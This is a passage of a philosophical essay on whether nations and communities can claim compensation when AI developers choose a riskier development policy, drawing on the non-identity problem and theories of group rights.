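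A diaspora is a harder case because it may contain many organised groups, such as churches and charities, without being one itself. It may also owe its existence to a wrong that an older people suffered. Much of today's Armenian diaspora exists because of the genocide that began in 1915, so it would be odd to say that the genocide left the diaspora worse off than it would otherwise have been. But the Armenian people already existed when the genocide began. A group that seems unable to complain of a wrong may be part of an older group that can.

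### Communities that a wrong brings into being

Sometimes a community owes its existence to the policy it complains about, and no older group can hold the complaint instead. Page called this the extended non-identity problem and expected it to affect groups much less often than individuals.

The most widely discussed example comes from the history of slavery in the United States. In a chapter of Chapman's *Compensatory Justice* (1991), the political scientist James Fishkin began with the writer Alex Haley, whose *Roots* traced his family back to people whom slavers kidnapped in West Africa. Haley's own claim to compensation faces the non-identity problem, because he would not have existed without the kidnapping.

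Fishkin then considered African Americans. He thought they are a group in a strong sense because they identify with one another and care how other members fare, and that both owe much to the history of discrimination. In an America where race had never played a major part, there might have been people with the same ancestry or appearance but no group with a strong sense of itself. If so, the group cannot say that it would have been better off without the injustice.

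Fishkin had once regarded this as decisive against compensating groups. He changed his mind because a group's non-existence differs from a person's. If Haley had never existed, he would have no life to compare with his actual one. But if African Americans had never become a distinct group, people would still have lived as individuals in a society that did not single them out by race, and Fishkin proposed using their lives as the benchmark. This compares different individuals, as does Hare's comparison of whoever fits a description, but Fishkin pointed out that any claim on behalf of a group has to allow for that.

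This is ingenious, but it shows how much compensation to pay more clearly than who is entitled to it. The benchmark works because ancestry and appearance would let us pick out the corresponding people in a society without racism. If Fast created a new people from migrants of forty nationalities, nobody in particular under Slow would correspond to them. We could get quite different sums depending on whether we compared their lives with those of people in the region or in the forty countries. Even if we agreed on a sum, it would not show that Fast had wronged the new people, since they would still owe their existence as a people to Fast.

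Fishkin attached two conditions to his proposal. First, payments should go mainly to the neediest members of the group, on the assumption that their need is connected to the injustice. He thought it would have been a travesty if Germany had mainly compensated Jews who escaped the Holocaust and neglected its surviving victims. Second, the payer should be an institution that committed the wrong and still exists, rather than people who merely descend from wrongdoers.

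### Later wrongs and failures to repair

Herstein accepted that slavery was a condition of the African American community's existence, and that whatever first created the community did not harm it. He denied that this defeats the claim, because slavery consisted of many wrongs over several centuries. Once the community had formed, later wrongs harmed it without determining whether it would exist.

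The date on which a community forms is hard to name, and the later wrongs certainly shaped the community that exists now. But shaping a group is not the same as creating it. A brutal school may do much to shape a boy's character, and it still harms him.

Herstein's argument can apply to AI only if there are later wrongs. Fast could be a policy that developers renew with each new system. Suppose the extra four percentage points of risk build up evenly over ten years, and a new community has formed by the end of the third year. The developers could still switch to Slow at that point. If they carry on, the new community can object to about 2.8 percentage points of the extra risk, because those later decisions do not bring it into existence. Suppose instead that all the extra risk comes from one irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous system that anyone can copy. If the community forms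 only after that step, and because of it, the developers make no later choice between Fast and Slow that it can complain about.

Herstein's other reply is that the group can complain about the failure to repair the original wrong. Even if that wrong was done to individuals who did not yet belong to a common group, and turned them into one, somebody should have compensated them for their losses. If nobody does, the group suffers, and it already exists by then. He took this approach from George Sher's *Transgenerational Compensation* (2005), which developed it for individuals.

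Sher's argument depends on timing. Suppose someone wrongs a couple, and the wrong affects when they later conceive a child. The child cannot complain about the original wrong. But the wrongdoer still owes the parents compensation after the conception, when paying them could not prevent that child from existing and would probably leave them better able to provide for the child. *Inheriting rights to reparation* (Daniel Butt, 2013) recounts a similar argument by Bernard Boxill about Beulah and Tom, who are freed from slavery without compensation and whose daughter Eulah grows up in poverty. Lukas Meyer extended the argument to later generations of people expelled from their homeland, where each generation's losses depend on what its parents should have received. In *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, Andrew Cohen (2009) tried to complete the argument that Boxill and Sher share.

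One weakness is that the parents might have spent all the money before the child could benefit. Butt reports that Sher accepted that the case for compensation weakens over time. Butt thinks this is a mistake because it treats the refusal to pay as a single event. His example is a gambler who is owed compensation for an injury and bets all his money on the number 13 every birthday. The gambler has lost ten years running. If the wrongdoer had paid at the start, the money would be gone, so it may look as if the refusal has cost the gambler nothing. Butt answers that the gambler has kept asking and the wrongdoer has kept refusing. The gambler would surely still be entitled to his money ten seconds after a losing bet, and it is not clear why ten years should make the difference.

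A nation could give the same answer to the suggestion that its government would have squandered any compensation. But Butt's argument depends on a debtor who keeps refusing to pay, and an AI company may no longer exist when its victims ask for compensation. A government that allowed or encouraged Fast is more likely to survive, which is one reason Fishkin's condition about long-lived institutions matters here.

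There must also have been a debt in the first place, so the timing of the catastrophe matters a great deal. Suppose it ruins a port city five years after the developers choose Fast. Most of the city's residents were alive when the developers chose, so they have an ordinary complaint. If nobody compensates them, and fifteen years later the displaced residents and their children have become a community of their own, that community can object to the continued failure to pay, because payment would not undo its existence.

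Now suppose the catastrophe comes after eighty years. Hardly anyone it injures was alive when the developers chose Fast, and on the usual view that choice did not make the rest worse off. If nobody suffered a loss in the meantime, nobody was owed repair, so there is no unmet claim for one generation to pass on to the next. This gap is awkward for a theory of AI risk because delayed catastrophes are the very cases that raise the non-identity problem. A careless act shortly before the catastrophe would be a new wrong to people already alive, but their complaint would be about that act, not Fast.

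A nation that existed when the developers chose and still exists when the catastrophe comes may be the party whose loss creates the debt, provided that nations can suffer losses of their own. The argument about repair then supports the claims of communities that later form from its ruins. That argument is weaker without a nation that existed from the start.

Inheritance can also connect a later claimant to an earlier one. *The Inheritance-Based Claim to Reparations* denies that slavery harmed the descendants of enslaved people, but allows that they may have inherited their ancestors' claims. The paper then rejects those inherited claims because of doubts about whether they exist, how large they are, what sums should be subtracted from them, and who now owes the money. A nation that survives avoids part of this difficulty because it already holds its own earlier claims and does not need to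 inherit them.

### Three versions of Fast and Slow

In the simplest version, the nation would survive to 2150 under either policy. Its citizens would be different people, but it would have developed from the same state, with a continuous legal order and people who regarded its history as theirs. The first premise of the group-based argument is then true, even if the country is far poorer under Fast or has lawfully changed how it makes decisions so much that its founders would not recognise it.

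The premise also holds if a catastrophe under Fast destroys the nation in 2110. The nation existed when the developers chose Fast and would have lasted longer under Slow, so its end is more like a death than a failure to be born. Its dispersed former citizens may have trouble finding anyone entitled to speak for it, but that problem is separate from non-identity.

In another version, AI-driven change divides the country. Suppose Fast makes one coastal region enormously rich, and the region secedes in 2090 because it resents sharing its income. The two resulting states cannot both be identical to the original, since they would then be identical to each other. One of them might continue it, as Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat at the United Nations in 1991. Or neither might, as when the Czech Republic and Slovakia each joined as a new member in 1993.

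It would be strange if a valuable claim depended entirely on which of these labels diplomats chose. Parfit argued that when a person divides in two, as in some thought experiments about brain transplants, what matters is each resulting person's connection to the original, even if neither is strictly the same person. A similar view seems sensible for states. The Czechs and Slovaks divided most federal property roughly two to one, in line with their populations, and could have divided a claim to compensation the same way.

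But successors can divide only a claim that their predecessor had. If the catastrophe comes in 2080, before the secession, it damages the original country, and both successors can inherit a share of the claim. If it comes in 2110, it damages two states that would not have existed under Slow. They can still say that the original country was exposed to danger, but a complaint about the damage to themselves as new states faces the extended non-identity problem. If one of them continues the original country, it has a stronger case than the other, even if the two suffered equally. This result is uncomfortable and gives some support to caring more about the connection with the old country than about strict identity.

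Mergers raise the same issues in reverse. When East Germany joined the Federal Republic in 1990, the Federal Republic continued with more territory and citizens. If Fast similarly leads one country to absorb another, the absorbing country keeps whatever claim it had. If two countries instead dissolve into a new federation, the federation may inherit claims from both, but it cannot say that it would have been better off under Slow. In either case, a people may outlast its state, as the Poles did, and a claim that belonged to the people need not disappear with their government.

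The hardest case is a new political community that arises only because of Fast. The new industrial region might attract migrants from forty countries and become independent within a generation. By 2150 it might have a parliament, a dialect and a founding story, and be organised enough to satisfy French or List and Pettit. None of this would help it object to the choice of Fast, because this is clearly a different-group choice. If the developers had chosen Slow, its members' ancestors would have stayed in their forty countries and the community would not exist.

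The new country can object to choices made after it formed, and to anyone's failure to repair losses for which they were already responsible. Many of its people might also belong to communities older than the choice, such as the Kurds or the Cherokee Nation, and could claim as members of those. But such a claim would cover only the damage to the older community. If a catastrophe destroyed the new country's parliament and scattered its people, but left the Kurds elsewhere much as they were, the Kurdish people could not claim for the loss of the new country.

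## Whether a community can be harmed when no member is worse off

A nation that would exist under both Fast and Slow could hold a claim over the choice between them, but only if it has something of its own to lose. The second premise of the group-based argument is that a community has interests beyond those of its members, and the third is that Fast sets back or endangers those interests. These premises matter most when no member is worse off, because members who are worse off can complain for themselves.

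### What the islanders lose

Page developed his group-centred view with low-lying Pacific states in mind. At the time, the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expected the sea to rise by about half a metre by 2100. In his Displaced Islanders case, Page imagined a community that had been dedicated to preserving its language and heritage. Its farms are now failing and most of its people have left. The emigrants need another language to earn a living on the mainland, and the elders agree that their community is close to collapse.

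Because of the non-identity problem, few of these islanders can complain as individuals about the emissions that raised the sea. A woman born on the mainland in 2080 may never have learned her grandmother's language, but she would probably not have existed under a stricter climate policy, and the elders might not have either.

The community, by contrast, existed before the policy and would have kept more of its speakers, ceremonies and livelihoods if earlier generations had emitted less. Page thought that such communities deserve concern and respect in their own right, and that undermining their practices is therefore objectionable even if no individual is worse off.

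Something has clearly deteriorated on the island, but a thing can deteriorate without being wronged. Nobody thinks that we wrong a bridge by neglecting it. Page therefore needed a reason to think that we owe the community itself a justification, and he looked for one in T. M. Scanlon's moral theory.

### A group's point of view

Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone who rejects a rule must have a complaint about it, and the act is wrong only if nobody can answer that complaint. This makes the non-identity problem especially difficult for Scanlon's view, because the people who live under the Depletion Policy have no complaint. The only people with a complaint may be those alive now, who would have to make sacrifices under the Conservation Policy.

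Scanlon set two conditions for a being to be owed a justification. Things must be able to go better or worse for it, and it must have a point of view, so that there is something it is like to be that being. Page saw no insurmountable obstacle to groups meeting both conditions, so he proposed extending Scanlon's test to them.

Organised groups plausibly meet the first condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives the example of a football club that aims to win matches. The club may do better by dropping a weak player, and even that player, as a loyal member, shares the club's interest in dropping them. We would not discover that interest by asking each member what would be good for their own life.

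The second condition is harder to meet. "What it is like" usually refers to conscious experience, and a football club presumably has none. Page meant something weaker, a group's perspective. A council that accepts the cost of a sea wall against the wishes of most councillors does have a perspective of a kind, but so does a tobacco company. If having aims and a perspective were enough, we would owe the company a justification for its own sake whenever a health policy reduced its sales.

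We could respond by admitting only certain kinds of group. The legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović holds that national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups can have value that does not depend on their contribution to members' wellbeing, a position he calls value collectivism. He excludes companies and trade unions because they owe their existence to law. In a review of Jovanović's work, Newman (2020) objects that this sharp division makes it hard to explain the collective bargaining rights that some legal systems give to unions. Newman also thinks we can justify irreducibly collective rights without fully adopting value collectivism.

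Page supported his revision with a common moral conviction. Most of us think many deaths are worse when they also end the victims' small indigenous community than when the same number of unrelated people die. I suspect most readers share this conviction, but it doesn't show who suffers the additional loss. It might be the community, the surviving relatives, or nobody in particular, as when a fire destroys the only copy of a great book.

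Page claimed to solve the non-identity problem only in "a limited, though important, range of cases". Even without the extended non-identity problem, his view would barely apply to a policy that shortens the lives of a million future people while their nations and cultures flourish.

### Cultural survival and individual freedom

The philosopher Will Kymlicka defends protecting cultures without assuming that groups matter in themselves. He argues that people need a culture to make meaningful choices about how to live, because it gives them options and helps them understand those options. Members of a threatened minority lack the secure culture that the majority takes for granted, so Kymlicka thinks they should have additional rights and resources. The minority may exercise these rights collectively, but the freedom of its individual members is what justifies them.

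Charles Taylor objected that Kymlicka's argument explains too little. It may justify help for people who can flourish only within a culture that is now under pressure, but not "measures designed to ensure survival through indefinite future generations". Many French speakers in Quebec want their descendants to speak French in two hundred years. But a child who grows up there in 2200 speaking only English could have an excellent range of choices, and Kymlicka would then have no reason to regret the change.

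Page drew two reasons from Taylor for going beyond Kymlicka. One is that communities are often moral entities themselves, not merely associations of people who matter. The other is that many people intensely want their community to survive, for reasons unrelated to their own wellbeing or their compatriots'.

Taylor is right about what follows from Kymlicka's argument, but this does not show that survival matters for its own sake. Someone could conclude that we should help people through the transition and then let the language go. How strongly people want the language to survive does not settle the question either. Some families intensely want a male heir to carry on the name, and we don't usually infer that the family line has a claim to continue.

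Kymlicka's argument also brings back the non-identity problem. Suppose a catastrophe under Fast leaves children in 2150 with a broken version of their parents' culture and no secure place in any other. They have the disadvantage that concerns him, but they would not have existed under Slow. He could reply that everyone is entitled to a secure culture, whether or not they could have existed with one. That would be a threshold standard for individuals, like those some philosophers use to define harm, and the community would no longer be the claimant.

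### Raz's collective rights

Joseph Raz offered a way for groups to have rights even though only individuals' interests justify them. A collective right exists, on his account, when three conditions hold:

- The interests of human beings justify placing somebody under a duty.
- These are people's interests, as members of a group, in a public good, meaning one that is available to all of them.
- No single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty.

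The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a city's pedestrians, who might together have a right to a network of safe walkways even though no single pedestrian's interest could justify the cost. This illustrates what the encyclopedia calls the *collective* conception of group rights, in which the members hold the right jointly. On the *corporate* conception, which Page needs, the group holds the right as a single entity.

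A right of this kind is only as secure as the individual interests it rests on. Suppose ten million people live in 2150 in a country that Fast has made poorer. If choosing Fast did not set back any of their interests, the total setback is zero.

Preda's *Group rights and shared interests* makes the related point that sharing an interest does not create a new one. When an orchestra plays a symphony, different parts combine into something new, but a shared interest is more like every player sounding the same note, which only makes the note louder. If sharing an interest did produce something new, that would be an irreducible interest of the group, as in the corporate conception. Preda concludes that genuine group rights based on interests require that conception, but leaves open whether groups can have them.

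Raz may have a way around this problem, because he asks whether an interest is important enough to justify a duty, not whether breaching the duty leaves someone worse off overall. People in 2150 surely have an interest in working institutions, even if they owe their existence to Fast. But this is the familiar reply that an act can violate a person's rights without making them worse off. It has to succeed for individuals first, since the group only adds weight to claims its members already have.

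Another difficulty is that the set of people who jointly hold a right changes whenever someone joins or leaves. The encyclopedia suggests that this may not matter much in practice if the members' interests stay reasonably continuous. That seems fair for Welsh speakers this year and next, since most of them are the same people. But it doesn't solve the problem for Fast and Slow, because none of the joint holders in 2150 under one policy would have lived under the other.

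Raz's account works much better for people who are alive when the developers choose. Their shared interest in their country's future might well be strong enough to support a collective right against the developers choosing Fast. This right would belong to the living, but we would still have to explain why they have an interest in events after their deaths.

### The objection from normative individualism

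Normative individualism is the view that only individuals matter morally in the end. Michael Hartney (1991), in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights*, used it to deny that groups have moral rights. He argued that even if a group is more than its members, it has no interests apart from theirs, and that "a nation's interest" should mean the sum of its citizens' interests. If he is right, the second premise of the group-based argument is false.

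The football club makes this version of the objection hard to accept, because the club can succeed or fail at its own aims, and its success need not match the sum of what is good for its members. Herstein, a normative individualist, grants that groups have interests and that we can harm them, but he denies that such harm matters morally unless it also affects individuals. This is the more serious challenge. He accepts the second and third premises but denies what the fourth requires, that a setback to a group's interests is enough to wrong the group.

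Giving groups moral standing is also politically risky. If the island community has a claim to survive, that claim might conflict with the wishes of a young islander who wants to leave. Kymlicka and other liberals try to prevent this by limiting group rights to claims against outsiders. The limit follows naturally from Raz's account, since a right that all the members hold together cannot be a right against one of them. But a community with its own standing could also have claims against its members. Page could, and probably should, insist that the islander's freedom always takes priority, but he would have to defend that as a separate principle.

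Seymour (2025), in *Individual and Collective Rights*, complains that philosophers such as Raz treat moral individualism almost as a religious principle, beyond question. Seymour prefers the corporate view of peoples that John Rawls took in *The Law of Peoples*. The complaint is partly fair, because stating that only individuals matter is no argument against someone who denies it. But individualists can also argue that a nation can suffer, enjoy things or be afraid only in the sense that its people do.

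Lyon (2022) takes a more conciliatory position in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*. Lyon agrees that individual lives are the ultimate reason anything matters, but argues that we may still have to direct our concern at groups. In one of his examples, labour regulators find that a company's owners have too much power over its workers, and propose a law to give workers a say. Before it takes effect, two of the owners lose their positions and become factory workers elsewhere, so the law benefits them too. The regulators were not worried about these two men when they proposed the law, but the benefit is no mistake, because they were concerned for workers, whoever the workers turned out to be.

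This is a sensible account of how we make policy, and Lyon extends it to people who do not yet exist. He answers the non-identity problem with Hare's idea that a choice can make things better for whoever fits a description. But like Hare's own comparison, his answer does not show that anybody has a claim. Lyon deliberately leaves open whether concern for groups creates rights and obligations.

The legal philosopher Makoto Usami doubts that we should look for a right-holder at all. *Intergenerational Rights* (Usami 2011) examines the proposal to replace the rights of future individuals with collective rights, and concludes that the motivation for such theories suffers from an ambiguity in the traditional contrast between perfect and imperfect duties. Perfect duties, on one common understanding, are owed to particular people who can demand their performance, whereas imperfect duties, such as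 charity, leave us some choice about whom to help and how. If we assume that any strict duty must be owed to someone who can demand it, we will naturally look for a claimant who avoids the non-identity problem.

Usami's *Rights versus Fairness*, also from 2011, proposes a duty of fair play as an alternative to rights. Rawls had developed this duty for people who benefit from a cooperative scheme. Someone who accepts the benefits must do their share to keep the scheme going. Similarly, a generation that has inherited functioning institutions might have to maintain them because of what it has received, so we wouldn't need to identify anyone it would harm. The proposal would give developers a reason to choose Slow, but replacing rights with fair play seems to give up the idea that a later community could hold a claim against them.

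### When a country disappears and everyone lives well

Individualists can illustrate their objection with a case in which only the community could have been harmed. Suppose that in 2090 a catastrophe under Fast makes a small country permanently uninhabitable. Nobody dies, and a rich neighbour offers everyone citizenship, housing and work. By 2150 the country's parliament has dissolved and nobody speaks its language. The descendants of its citizens are healthier and richer than the country's people would have been under Slow, and none of them minds the change.

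Even on Hare's comparison there is no loss here, because the descendants of the country's citizens, whoever they turn out to be, are better off under Fast. Any complaint the country still has cannot depend on how well anyone lives in 2150.

A defender of the group-centred view can fairly say that other people's welfare does not show whether a victim has lost something. Suppose somebody painlessly kills a man in his sleep, and the killing eventually leads to the birth of someone happier. We would not excuse the killer because everyone now alive is doing well, since the loss was the dead man's. If a country can also be a victim, the happiness of people who live after it has gone does not show that it lost nothing.

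This reply blocks a quick argument for individualism, but it depends on the end of a country being relevantly like a death. In *Collective rights and the value of groups*, Haksar (1998) distinguishes things that are intrinsically good from beings that are ends in themselves. We may not replace an end in itself with a merely potential being, even if the replacement would do more good. Haksar suggests that only beings with an irreducible consciousness have this status in the primary sense, which would normally exclude groups. On this view, the disappearance of a language could be a real loss, and a reason against Fast, without the language or its community being a victim.

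I think that is the right description of the lost language. The lost country has a better case, because it was governing itself. Suppose its citizens had debated for ten years and voted to join their neighbour, knowing that their language would probably die out. The parliament would still have closed and the language would still have vanished, but few people would say that anyone had wronged the country. The catastrophe is different because outsiders' decisions ended a political body that was still deciding its own future. We can see that difference without attributing consciousness to the country or comparing the lives of its citizens' descendants.

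Recent work on self-determination gives this reply some support. In *Ecological Sustainability*, Kwan (2025) argues that a people spanning generations has a duty to itself to live sustainably, because sustainability is a precondition of its right to govern itself. If a people can have a continuing interest in self-government, outsiders set back that interest when they destroy the conditions for self-government.

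Individualists will answer that self-government matters because of the people who govern themselves. This is a strong answer, but they then have to identify which people are harmed. The citizens of 2090 lose their country, but they owe their existence to Fast, so it is hard to say that Fast left them worse off. The citizens who were alive when the developers chose would have existed either way, but many of them are dead by 2090. Janna Thompson's theory of lifetime-transcending interests is one attempt to explain why the dead might still have a stake in what happens then.

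### Herstein's constitutive harm

Herstein took another approach, which lets later people complain as individuals. He called the harm in question *constitutive harm*. Consider Rita, who is born in 2120 in a country that a catastrophe under Fast has already badly damaged. She speaks its language, takes part in its public life and thinks of its history as her own. The argument that the damage to her country harms her has four steps:

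1. The country existed before the developers chose, and Fast has left it worse off than it would have been under Slow.
2. Some of what happens to a group is good or bad for its members simply because they are members. Herstein's example is a "Harvard Man" for whom a fall in the university's prestige is a personal setback, whereas a change to the cafeteria menu is not.
3. Some attachments help to make a person who they are. Herstein means this in the everyday sense in which someone might say that being a Catholic or a South African is part of who they are, not in the sense that concerns which egg and sperm they came from.
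4. When a person has an attachment of this kind, serious damage to the group is bad for them as a matter of who they are.

Herstein thinks that Fast can benefit Rita on balance and also harm her constitutively. The obvious objection is that Rita owes her worthwhile life to Fast, so she seems to have gained more than she lost. Herstein thinks this objection treats harm as a net total, with existence counted as a very large benefit. It assumes what the philosopher Michael Sandel called an "unencumbered self", a person who has interests but stands apart from all of them. Rita does not stand apart from her interest in her country. The person who receives the benefit of existing is already someone for whom the country's ruin is bad, so the benefit cannot cancel the harm without changing who she is.

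Herstein said he was not relying on the idea that Rita's existence and an undamaged country are impossible to compare. He held that the harm remains even if her existence is worth far more to her than an undamaged country would be.

That much is believable, because benefits often leave losses in place. A widower may remarry and be happier than before, but his first wife's death is still a loss to him. But the widower once had a life with his first wife, while Rita never had an undamaged country and never could have had one. Herstein's best answer is that the comparison belongs to the first step and is about the country. Rita's interest is in how her country fares, and it would have fared better under Slow, so we do not have to compare her life with another she might have led.

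A critic could still distinguish between what is bad for something we love and what is bad for us. A football supporter may be sorry that the club sold its old ground before they were born, but it would be a stretch to say that the sale harmed them. Herstein would reply that most people's attachment to a club is not deep enough. His account is most convincing for people whose language or religion organises much of their lives, and less so for people who seldom think about their nationality.

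He also admitted that showing harm does not establish a right to a remedy, since we must still show who is liable and consider competing reasons. Developers could offer the same defence as Parfit's surgeon if Fast was justified on other grounds.

### Later people who do not care

Herstein acknowledged that not everyone forms a deep attachment to the group they come from. He thought that feelings are evidence of constitutive harm but do not create it, because people can be mistaken about their own interests. He gave the example of a child born Jewish whom a Catholic family in Poland hides and raises during the Second World War. Unlike learning their parents' hair colour, learning later of their Jewish origins may change who that person is, whether or not they welcome it, because of what those origins mean in their society.

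His account therefore has different implications for different people in 2150.

| Person | Does damage to the country constitutively harm them? |
|---|---|
| Rita, who speaks the language and lives by the country's customs | Yes, if the damage is serious |
| Her brother, who says the country means nothing to him, although it shaped him and others see him as one of its people | Quite possibly |
| A man who learns at forty that his grandparents came from there | Depends on what such origins mean in his society |
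| A woman with the same ancestry, which has no importance for her or anyone around her | No |

It seems presumptuous to tell the brother, who is content, that his social identity means he has been harmed, especially if other people's attitudes are part of the reason. Herstein could reply that some people do underestimate what they have lost. But the more weight he gives to social identity, the less say individuals have over what counts as good for them.

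Attachment also does not guarantee that damage to the group is bad for a member. Herstein pointed out that a black and a white South African might both have been deeply attached to apartheid-era society. A serious setback to the regime could have been good for one and bad for the other, because the country had such different significance in their lives.

The woman in the last row presents a more serious difficulty. If everyone becomes like her, as in the country whose people moved abroad and forgot it, there is no constitutive harm. Suppose a catastrophe leaves 100,000 people deeply attached to a ruined nation, a generation later only 10,000 remain, and eventually there are none. The number of people with a complaint falls as the destruction becomes more complete. Herstein accepts that claims lapse when groups change or overcome past wrongs. That is reasonable for a nation that has recovered,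 but much harder to accept for one that has ceased to exist.

The group-centred view avoids this result because it treats the end of the nation as the nation's own loss. But it requires rejecting normative individualism, a step Herstein's account was meant to avoid.

### The poorer community

In the poorer-community outcome of Fast, the country survives the catastrophe and many of its people are still attached to it. Poverty is not the kind of damage Herstein mainly had in mind, though the case otherwise seems ideal for his view. He counted only serious setbacks to a group as a whole, such as exile, persecution, public humiliation and the destruction of a culture, and he gave no exact test of seriousness.

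Suppose average income in 2150 is $30,000 but would have been $60,000 under Slow. Rita has a smaller flat and a worse local hospital than people would have had under Slow. These are setbacks to personal interests that do not depend on her attachment to the country. Herstein conceded that the non-identity problem defeats complaints of this kind, even from someone who grows up in a shattered community.

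Whether Rita suffers constitutive harm depends on what the poverty has done to the country. Perhaps its universities have closed, half its young people have emigrated and foreign creditors dictate its laws. Those are plausibly losses to the country as a whole, and they affect things people like Rita are attached to. But a country could have half the income it would otherwise have had and still keep its schools, language and independence. If it were still richer than it is today, it would be hard to argue that its citizens suffered constitutive harm merely because a different policy would have made it even richer.

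Page's view supports a similar distinction, because he was concerned with communities that die out or whose practices decay. His argument therefore applies much more clearly to closed schools than to lower wages. But a state has an interest in its tax revenue, so on the group-centred view a large fall in revenue could count as a loss to the state. We would also have to count the country's gains under Fast before the catastrophe. If several decades of higher income paid for new universities that survived it, the country might be worse off in some respects and better off in others.

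Rita has no personal claim to the missing $30,000 a year on either view. She may be able to complain about the closed universities and the loss of self-government, as a citizen on Page's view or on her own behalf on Herstein's. On Herstein's view, she can make that complaint only while the original wrong is still harming the group. If the country had fully recovered by 2180, someone born there in 2190 would have no constitutive harm to complain about, however much their grandparents had suffered.

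## Claims based on membership in a community across generations

Page and Herstein looked for damage to a country or to the people attached to it. Other philosophers start from what members of a community owe one another across generations. If they are right, Rita may be entitled to a working country simply because it is her turn to inherit one. She could then complain that she didn't receive one, without showing that anyone made her worse off.

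### Burke's partnership

Edmund Burke, the Irish-born politician and critic of the French Revolution, wrote in 1790 that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and "those who are to be born". Thomas Paine thought this was absurd. He replied that the dead and the unborn are both "nonentities" who can never meet, so neither could have obligations to the other. Thomas Jefferson compared each generation to a separate nation, with no more right to bind the next generation than a foreign country.

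But Jefferson also held that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use someone else's property without damaging it. Someone with a usufruct over an orchard, for example, may pick the apples but not cut down the trees. Dees (2023) points out in *A Partnership for the Ages* that Jefferson thereby accepted a duty to leave the world in as good a state as he found it.

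Dees defends Burke's partnership without Burke's reverence for tradition. He admits that the partnership is strange, since most people never agreed to join it and those who break its terms have usually died before anyone can complain. He thinks it is more like a marriage than a medical practice. Doctors who share a practice will dissolve it if it stops giving them the income and time off they wanted. A married couple also want the marriage itself to last, because each can then plan a career or a family around the other's support. Citizens rely on their society in a similar way.

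Nobody consented to these obligations, so Dees thinks they have authority only because they generally serve the interests of all the generations involved. He derives their content from the rule that no generation should impose on another an obligation it would not accept itself. To be consistent, people who want to inherit a decent society must be willing to leave one. They should pass on a world at least as good as the one they found, and somewhat better in return for the resources they used, if they can.

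That condition excuses a lot. The generation that fought the Second World War left large debts, and Dees thinks its successors should be grateful anyway. He is much less forgiving about dangers that people could foresee. Nobody could have predicted the date of the 2020 pandemic, but Ebola in 1976 and SARS in 2003 had given enough warning, and he says we deserve our descendants' scorn for being unprepared. AI developers who publish warnings about their own technology could hardly claim they didn't know of the danger.

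Dees assumes that the non-identity problem has some solution and does not use the partnership to solve it. He mentions two solutions from Parfit's last article, one of which is to judge outcomes impersonally. We therefore still need to know why a later partner who exists only because a term of the partnership was broken could complain about the breach.

### Who belongs to the community

Martin Golding, one of the first philosophers to write about future generations, argued in 1972 that we have obligations to future people only if they belong to our moral community. As Könczöl explains in *Rights and Future Persons* (2023), this means they must share our values, and the further ahead we look, the less sure we can be that they will. If we made sacrifices for people in the distant future, we would give up interests we are sure of for interests we can only guess at.

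Golding also noticed that what we do now affects what later people will value. Suppose that under Fast, AI tutors and companions give people in 2150 a very different idea of a good life, whereas Slow would have changed their outlook much less. On Golding's condition, the developers would owe less to the people they had changed more. This is awkward, because parents cannot escape their duties to a child by raising the child to have peculiar tastes. Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations*, reasonably complained that Golding's account leads to "an odd and undesirable form of relativism".

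Avner de-Shalit, in *Why Posterity Matters*, developed the idea of a community across generations more fully. He argued that anyone who accepts obligations to living members of their community, because the community is part of who they are, should accept that it extends into the future. People already treat it as extending into the past. They baptise or circumcise their children as their ancestors did, open parliaments with old ceremonies, and honour soldiers who died defending "us" before most of us were born. De-Shalit did not try to persuade people who deny that membership creates obligations.

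According to de-Shalit, cultural interaction and moral similarity hold such a community together. Cultural interaction is a continuing debate in which each generation responds to earlier ones. The participants need never meet. Dees, for example, was still arguing with Burke after more than two centuries. Moral similarity is a set of attitudes and values that members more or less share. Because members must be free to criticise these values, and to leave, the debate also changes the values. Eventually, some generation will probably no longer see itself as part of the same community.

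De-Shalit therefore thought that our positive duties, such as providing resources, fade with time. People might listen if asked to save coal for those living six or twelve generations from now, he wrote, but they would find it ridiculous to save it for someone in 3993. He thought the duty not to cause enormous harm doesn't fade, and that it required an end to nuclear energy because of the danger of leaks. He compared our duties to the very remote future, which he did not base on membership, to what many Westerners feel they owe to starving people in Somalia.

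People in the very remote future could base claims over AI risk only on the duty against harm, which the non-identity problem affects just as it does in Parfit's risky energy policy case. Someone in 2150 is close enough to be a fellow member of the community, so they could also claim a share of what it passes on.

### Thompson's argument

The Australian philosopher Janna Thompson based duties between generations on the interests of ordinary citizens. She defined a lifetime-transcending interest as an interest in things that existed before a person's life or could exist after it, such as their grandchildren's welfare, a political cause or their nation's history. This definition is among the extracts in the University of Notre Dame's *Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"*.

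Thompson argued that even selfish people often depend on interests in what happens after death, although many people seem to have no such interests themselves. A millionaire who locks away a great painting enjoys this only because other people value it as part of their heritage, and misers hoard money, which other people value, rather than brightly coloured string. In *Janna Thompson*, a review of Thompson's book on the subject, Wilhelm (2012) found this convincing but thought Thompson should have given it more space. Her argument doesn't require everyone to have these interests, just as protecting religious freedom doesn't require everyone to have a religion.

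Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most citizens have lifetime-transcending interests, which are central to living a meaningful life.
2. These interests entitle them to make certain demands of their successors, for example that nobody slander them after their death.
3. People who make such demands must honour similar demands from their predecessors.
4. Predecessors can legitimately demand that later generations receive the heritage and institutions they preserved for them.
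5. People can go on making and honouring these demands only if each generation maintains the institutions that support the practice.
6. Each generation must therefore honour its predecessors' legitimate demands and provide for its successors.

Thompson illustrated the third premise with Aunt Mabel, a fundamentalist Christian who wants to be buried with her organs intact. Her only surviving relative is an atheist who would rather donate the organs and cremate the body. But the atheist also wants people to respect her own wishes when she dies, so she has reason to support a general practice of respecting the wishes of the dead, and to bury Mabel as she asked. For this argument, it is enough that Mabel had good reason to make the request while she was alive, whether or not the burial does her any good.

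Vernon (2009), in *Intergenerational Rights?*, objected that a society could reject the practice altogether. Jefferson proposed a new constitutional convention every nineteen years, because by then a new majority of voters would have replaced the old one. A country that agreed with him would not expect later people to keep its laws or pay its debts, so it need not accept the same burdens from its predecessors. Jefferson's followers would presumably still want their wills respected, but respecting wills is a much smaller commitment than preserving a parliament.

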